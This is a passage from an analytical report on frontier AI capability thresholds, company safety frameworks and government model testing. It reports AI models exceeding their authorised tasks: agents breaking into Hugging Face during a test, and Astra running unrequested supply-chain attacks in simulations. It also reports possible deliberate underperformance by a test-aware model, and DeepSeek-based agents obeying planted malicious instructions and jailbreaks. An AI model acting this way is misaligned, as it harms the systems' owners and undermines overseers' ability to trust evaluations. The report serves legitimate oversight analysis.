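Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the dangerous ability ($d=20\%$), and a model with the ability passes the test 95% of the time ($t=95\%$). If only 10% of models without the ability pass, a pass raises the chance to 70% and a failure lowers it to about 1%, so either result is informative. As models improve, more of those without the dangerous ability pass. Once 90% do, a pass raises the chance only from 20% to 21%. The company then learns almost nothing about the danger from a pass, but it can no longer cite a failed test as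 evidence that the model is safe.

By the end of 2025, every leading model that UK AISI tested beat experts at written troubleshooting in biology, but the largest public laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices. In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that the model had not crossed either of the thresholds then in question, one for weapons and one for AI research, but Anthropic added that it was getting harder to rule them out.

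### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's framework covers three areas and sets two levels in each. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with tools, makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
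| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| AI research | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

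The fixed 2021 baseline for biology prevents small gains from building up unnoticed over a series of models.

OpenAI's framework requires strong security and safeguards against misuse before the company releases a model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity. At the High level in AI research, it requires only the security. A model at the Critical level in any area needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

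OpenAI's safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members. A committee of the board can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a newer process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers.

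Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. For AI research, it considers whether a model could replace its research staff and whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress. A table in the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists capability thresholds alongside the protections Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

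Anthropic has relied less on its formal policy in handling cyber ability. In spring 2026, it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive work because the model was so good at hacking. The policy did not require this restriction.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protection. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations" as the core of its assessment, which also includes a wider analysis of the model's abilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The company says it applies some protections before a model reaches a level, which makes it less important to determine exactly when that happens. According to ConductAtlas, an internal body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the model is safe enough) before broad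 release.

A rule-out argument depends on thorough elicitation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of 12 companies' policies, found that all 12 covered accountability but only seven, including those of these three companies, covered elicitation. OpenAI's framework requires testers to use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and treats even the resulting score as a lower bound.

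### OpenAI's precautionary "High" ratings

OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its coming models might reach the High level in biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a browser and other tools. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as High and applied the safeguards for that level without first proving that it could help a novice make a weapon.

Something similar happened in cybersecurity a few months later. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then said it would plan as if each new model could reach the High level. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model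 it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

The benchmark was useful here mainly because it showed a trend. Scores on prepared exercises rose 49 points in three months, to 76%, which made it risky to assume that the next model couldn't attack a company's network. The 76% score alone doesn't show that a model can do this. Part of the rise may be due to the choice of models, because GPT-5 was a general model and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was built for programming.

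Companies that rate a model "High" as a precaution can act before proving that it is dangerous, which is sensible when proof might require a catastrophe. But the label then covers both models that have the dangerous ability and models that only might have it, and customers and officials can't tell from the label alone which kind they are dealing with.

### How GPT-6 Astra became "Critical"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. On 1 September it named Astra the first model to reach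 the Critical level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the change. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. ExploitBench uses publicly known flaws, and OpenAI was concerned that these were in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. These flaws became public between June and August, after Astra's knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, so they are unlikely to have been in its training data. Astra again did much better than Sol.

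Even a perfect score on the new set would not meet the definition of Critical, which concerns flaws that nobody has yet found. However, Astra discovered and used two such flaws while working on the tasks, so the benchmark accidentally produced some evidence relevant to that definition.

Expert-led tests supplied the more direct evidence. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a web page. It also found several flaws in a well-defended operating system and used them to give an ordinary user's account full control.

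The definition requires "many" critical systems and flaws of all severity levels, but OpenAI describes successes against only one browser and one operating system, in addition to the two V8 flaws. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence, or it may have interpreted the definition loosely because it preferred to call Astra Critical too early rather than too late. In either case, OpenAI relied on judgement as well as scores.

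OpenAI released Astra despite its rating because it concluded that the model's safeguards reduced the risk enough. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol, which leaves about one in twelve for filters and monitoring to catch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

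The framework's requirement to halt development had little visible effect. In August, OpenAI had not yet designated Astra as Critical, so it could continue any work that met the new rules. When it did make the designation, it declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. OpenAI could argue that this is how a precautionary system should work, since it tightened controls more than three weeks before it was sure they were necessary.

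The larger interruption that summer came when OpenAI paused the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that attack and the early evidence about Astra, which took no part in it, as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. Capability scores helped determine which safeguards OpenAI applied, but its largest delays were at least partly due to how its models behaved.

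### New tests for the next threshold

When a model reaches the High level, the company needs harder tests to rule out Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, therefore separates the biology tests it uses for the High level from those for Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cyber and High in biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level in AI research.

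Some of the newer biology tests come closer to real research. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI took the answers from 21 unpublished results by seven academics, so the model can't have memorised them. Another test, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms.

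OpenAI calls these tests exploratory, and they are probably too new to rule anything out with confidence. One problem is their small sample size. If a model predicted 70% of 21 independent results correctly, the standard error would be 10 percentage points, so a set of that size could show a large change between models but not a modest one.

Harder tests also lose their value if a model recognises them and underperforms. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and its scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi worries that deliberate underperformance could have contributed, though a slight fall is weak evidence of it. OpenAI's framework recommends using methods that overcome underperformance, or else making a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. Such an estimate is hard to make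 without knowing how much the model is underperforming.

Real discoveries may eventually replace some benchmarks. In November OpenAI raised the rating of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, from High to Critical. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers using the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which its maker, Mozilla, classed as high-severity. They had also written working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These results don't depend on an answer key or a test designer's idea of a realistic task. However, they partly reflect the researchers' skill, and Critical is defined by what a model can do without human help.

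### Anthropic's case against CB-2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This wording is a concern because a model can significantly help a capable group and still fall below the threshold for new weapons.

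Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5, released in July, partly by comparing it with earlier models. It judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and was comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research. If those models were below a threshold, Opus 5 probably was too. This approach avoids repeating every expensive study for each release, and benchmarks suit it because all the models attempt the same tasks. But any mistake in assessing the earlier model carries over to the assessment of the later one.

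Anthropic reached the same conclusion about chemical and biological weapons for Opus 5.5 in September, and found no sustained doubling of the speed of its research. No benchmark measures that speed directly. If AI makes a share $a$ of the work $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/k}.$$

If programming and running experiments take up 60% of researchers' time, and a model makes that part five times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1.9 times as fast. Even if the model did that part instantly, research would be only 2.5 times as fast. Reaching OpenAI's Critical level of five times the 2024 speed would require AI to speed up at least 80% of the work. A company whose models top every programming benchmark could therefore truthfully report that its research had not doubled in speed.

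Even modest benchmark gains could speed up research a great deal if they come in a neglected part of the work, such as choosing which experiment to run. To detect that speedup, the company has to observe its own staff and projects, and outsiders can't easily repeat those observations. Anthropic also judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, which is a judgement about jobs rather than a test score. METR's outside tests of Mythos 5 were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion about AI research.

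### What government tests changed

OpenAI promised in August to work with government agencies on testing Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two sections on UK AISI's tests, both before the chapter on capability thresholds. One covers the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and the other covers how easily people can monitor its reasoning. The announcement that rated Astra Critical cites OpenAI's benchmarks and expert-led tests but no government result.

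A later UK AISI result supports the Critical rating. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a security-reviewed design and no deliberately planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models broke into it with their cyber safeguards switched off. This is close to the second part of OpenAI's definition, which concerns complete attacks on well-defended targets. But AISI published the result on 1 December, three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra and two weeks after that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

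OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but the company's test results alone gave far too favourable a picture of the model's behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, which tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task, Sol did so in 56% of cases and Astra never did. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Astra carried out unrequested attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulation runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra's greater skill could explain part of this difference, because testers can only count an attack if the model is able to complete it.

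There is no public sign that a government result moved any of these models across a threshold or stopped a release. The institutes may have influenced decisions privately, since they share findings with companies before publication.

### Reworded thresholds and self-assessment

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their thresholds as models approached them. According to its record of changes, Anthropic added a weapons threshold in March 2025 for help to moderately resourced state programmes and split its AI research threshold in two. A later revision widened the group of insiders that its security standard did not have to stop. In February 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the company's decision on the Opus 4.6 release that month but thought the process behind it "is breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

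*Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports Anthropic's defence that the old thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. This is plausible, because nobody had written such thresholds before, and keeping a bad definition for consistency would be a mistake. But a company that rewrites a threshold when it already has a model near it will struggle to show that the model's results did not influence the wording. It could publish the new definition before it tests the next model, as CAISI did with its choice of benchmarks.

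OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fell behind its models. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised that version for not specifying what OpenAI would do at that level. In August 2026 OpenAI promised a revision, but it does not appear to have published one before it classified Astra as Critical two weeks later. By then it had described many of its new controls in separate posts, but nobody could compare them with a standard set in advance.

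A related objection is that the companies assess their own models. Google DeepMind's latest framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI promises independent testing of capabilities only when it thinks a release warrants it and the testing is "available and feasible". An employee who wants to call a model dangerous may have to argue against a launch worth a great deal of money to the company.

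Companies respond that they have added checks. OpenAI's board can overrule management, and Anthropic's 2026 policy introduced regular Risk Reports and outside review, according to AINews. Companies have also reported results that were inconvenient to them. OpenAI rated Astra Critical when it could have kept calling the evidence uncertain, and even thezvi, usually a harsh critic, praised it for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level in AI research. These admissions are some evidence of good faith, but outsiders can't tell from them how many close decisions went the other way.

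### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Critics say this removes the main reason to care about the thresholds, because companies have much less reason to fear a test result that can't stop development.

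Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. It reasons that one company's pause achieves little if less careful companies carry on. But every leading company could make this argument at the same time, in which case none of them would pause.

The other two companies' frameworks also take competitors into account. Google DeepMind says its security measures will bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The announcement would at least let outsiders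 see when OpenAI had lowered its safeguards because of competition rather than a test result.

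## What governments do with the results

Companies judge for themselves whether a model has reached one of their thresholds, so a government that has tested the same model needs another way for its findings to have an effect. It can share its findings privately with the developer, brief other parts of government, publish them, or use a legal power if it has one. Britain and the United States have mostly relied on the first three. The EU has legal powers to act on evaluation findings. The United States also used a legal power against two models in June 2026, though its testers seem to have had little influence on the decision.

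### Fixes made in private

UK AISI has no right to see a model, so it has to offer developers findings that they want. The best-documented examples of such findings come from tests of safeguards and security. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that some of them had led to engineering fixes. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over the systems the agent was using, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

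Capability scores are harder for a developer to act on than jailbreak reports. A jailbreak report includes a prompt that engineers can learn to block, but a finding that a model is good at troubleshooting cell cultures describes a skill the company probably wants to sell. The company can restrict access or add filters, but these measures drive away customers or make the model less convenient to use.

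Companies' documents now include British findings more often than American ones. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies chose not to publish.

There appears to be no public case of UK AISI's findings delaying a release, though they may have done so without public disclosure. If a finding led a company to spend another week on its filters, outsiders would see the later launch date but not the reason for it.

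The institute also chooses what to tell the public. It withheld model names and details of hazardous tasks from its trends report, but named the models in its studies of cheating and hacking. Until 2026 its published evaluations covered only American systems, according to an article in Just Security by a former US State Department official who led the department's AI diplomacy.

UK AISI is well connected within the British government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Transformer adds that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. A worrying result can therefore reach senior officials quickly, but these connections don't give the institute the power to hold back a model's release.

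### The American testing agreements

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI extended a system that already covered OpenAI and Anthropic. Edwards reported that the new agreements also support testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. This lets some officials see a model's performance directly instead of waiting for a summary.

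The public has no such access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Only the government and the companies have seen most of CAISI's results.

White House officials soon told CAISI to take down the announcement of the new agreements while they completed an executive order on AI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models, so the removal does not seem to have ended the agreements.

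### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed that order on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the security agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review with the following steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this, using classified benchmarks of advanced cyber capabilities.
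2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together. Their early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

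The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about which models qualify. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The review covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Thirty days would also be too short for a thorough biology test, since the laboratory work alone took eight weeks in the largest public trial with novices.

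The Congressional Research Service says the review could miss a dangerous model if its developer declines to take part, the definition is too narrow, or the time is too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money. Officials finished the framework in August but did not make it public, so outsiders can't check whether it deals with any of these problems.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. If the benchmarks contained faulty items like those that public audits found in SWE-bench Verified, no such audit could expose them. The federation also criticises the lack of public criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get valuable early access.

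It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. However, they depend on government contracts, many from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of the companies.

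### How the government took two models offline

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used a different power to restrict two models that Anthropic had just released.

On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers instead of trying to separate users by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Associated Press'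 *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) describes it as the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

According to Anthropic, officials worried about a possible way around safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for cyber tasks, such as finding flaws in software. The company considered the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the evidence justified taking two models offline.

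CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle between senior officials and business leaders with access to the president. It says CAISI played a similarly minor role in the administration's decision to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

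The suspension also affects developers' reasons for taking part in the voluntary review. Showing the government a model early may get a developer help with its safeguards, but it may also give officials a reason to restrict the model. Developers might still take part if they expect officials to treat unreviewed models more harshly.

### What stopped in June, and what didn't

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the executive order. The sources said some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model evaluation. There was also a security argument for the instruction, since Mythos had made officials more worried about AI-assisted attacks and attackers can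 use a detailed report to choose a model.

However, CAISI published two more assessments in July, so the halt was not complete:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the instruction to stop publishing |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| Late July | CAISI and UK AISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3 |
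| 16 October | NIST and two security agencies publish practices on control incidents |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing research |
| 24 November | The centre publishes draft guidance on uplift studies |

Both July assessments were of Chinese models. The most likely explanation is that officials made an exception for them, because the president's 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. No official appears to have confirmed this.

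The centre does not seem to have published a model assessment since July. If officials had only paused to implement the order, they should have resumed around August, when they finished the framework. The Associated Press is therefore right about model assessments, but its wording is too broad, because the centre has continued to publish guidance.

In a letter on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", while accepting that some results should stay secret (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for warning businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

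Officials had also held back results before June. According to the former official in Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. By contrast, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared about a week after the model's release. The GLM-5.2 assessment took a month, including the nine days between the end of the work and publication, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). These cases suggest the long delays come more from officials' decisions than from the testing.

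The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that in October 2024 about 40 researchers in a NIST exercise found 139 new ways round the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never published the report, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former staff member said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too.

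### A small centre close to the White House

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the US centre, now called CAISI, has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head. By comparison, Epoch AI's extended attempts at 68 Erdős problems with one model cost over $220,000, about 2% of that budget.

The Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, and Transformer at almost six times. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million. They differ mainly because Transformer counts half of a two-year loan as US funding, which brings the US total to about $15 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

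In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Fall replaced him but resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

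Some evidence suggests that CAISI's test results might have more influence if its staff had direct access to senior White House staff. Senior White House staff helped shape the Fable and Mythos decision, while CAISI, which reported through the Commerce Department at the time, had little influence on it.

However, the White House had already removed a director, taken down an announcement and stopped the centre's reports on models. These steps suggest that the centre already had little independence, and they make it hard to believe that the new arrangement will protect unwelcome findings. Because the arrangement is informal, there are also no public rules about who can change a report. The centre could gain influence within government while the public learns less about its work.

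In October Trump also created a White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, to ensure that America leads in AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that it answers to him and his chief of staff. The Associated Press does not say whether the testers now report to this group. If they do, the group responsible for keeping American companies ahead would be the first to receive a result that might slow one of them.

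Companies have also agreed to work with independent auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House, which may reduce the centre's role. The companies can limit these auditors' access or stop using them. A government tester is harder to replace, but it also needs the companies' consent.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill would make it harder for a future administration to abolish the centre, but it would not oblige companies to submit models or act on the results. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million.

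### Comparisons with China as a political argument

American officials have used comparisons of American and Chinese models more publicly than any other results. In May 2025 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to have the institute benchmark Chinese models against American ones, according to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safety Institute to Counter China's Growing AI Threat*. The AI Action Plan made this an official task two months later.

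On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its first large comparison, which tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The results support part of this. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and the gap was largest in programming and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. But weaker performance alone doesn't make a model dangerous to rely on.

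CAISI's security tests are more relevant to that claim. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results give businesses good reason to be careful with those DeepSeek models, but they don't justify conclusions about "foreign AI" in general, since CAISI tested models from only one foreign company.

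The claim that DeepSeek's models cost more is based on one American model, which achieved similar results to DeepSeek's best model at 35% lower cost on average. A customer choosing another American model might have paid more.

Later comparisons were less favorable to American companies. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, which Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, however, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with an American model only six months older and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. This was awkward for an administration that wanted to promote American technology, because it implied that no American company had a better open-weight model. CAISI published the finding anyway, which is some evidence of its integrity.

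The joint assessment of Kimi K3 was also mixed. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model was much worse at hacking than the leading American models but better than every other open-weight model, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

The public sees only some of the results, which is a bigger problem than any one comparison. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, and CAISI has instructions to publish what it finds. American companies give CAISI access under confidential agreements, and their models appear in its reports mainly for comparison. Readers therefore learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones, even if every published figure is accurate.

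### What the EU can require

The EU's AI Act makes developers responsible for testing. It applies most strictly to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training takes more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that level, and the Act's criteria for doing so include benchmarks and capability evaluations.

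Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that sign agree to test for risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, and to send the AI Office a report on each model. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

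The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can test a model when a company's documents don't settle whether the company has complied. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, and it can also order the company to restrict or recall the model. It can fine a company for breaking the rules or refusing access to a model, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

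A company does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so the Commission will often use these powers on models that people are already using. Recalling an open-weight model would not remove the copies that users had already downloaded.

The Commission does not appear to have publicly restricted a model or fined a developer under these powers so far. It may be using them privately, since a request for documents need not become public. A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in court, and its lawyers would have good reason to question an evaluation's sample size, scaffold and answer key. An evaluation that was good enough for a private warning might not hold up in court.

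### Which routes can stop a release

| Route | Known effect | Can it stop or delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback from UK AISI or CAISSI | Fixes to safeguards and security | Only if the developer chooses to wait |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | No public result | Only if the developer takes part |
| Published assessments | Comparisons, warnings to users and political arguments | No, except through public pressure |
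| American export controls | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline | Yes |
| The EU's AI Act | No public restriction or fine | Yes, within the EU, but it requires no approval before release |

The two ways to compel a company have opposite weaknesses. Export controls worked within a day, but the government did not have to publish test results or show that it had followed its testers' advice. The AI Act ties the Commission's powers more closely to evidence, which should make its decisions easier to check. But companies replace their leading models every few months, and nobody yet knows whether the Commission can gather evidence quickly enough to keep up.
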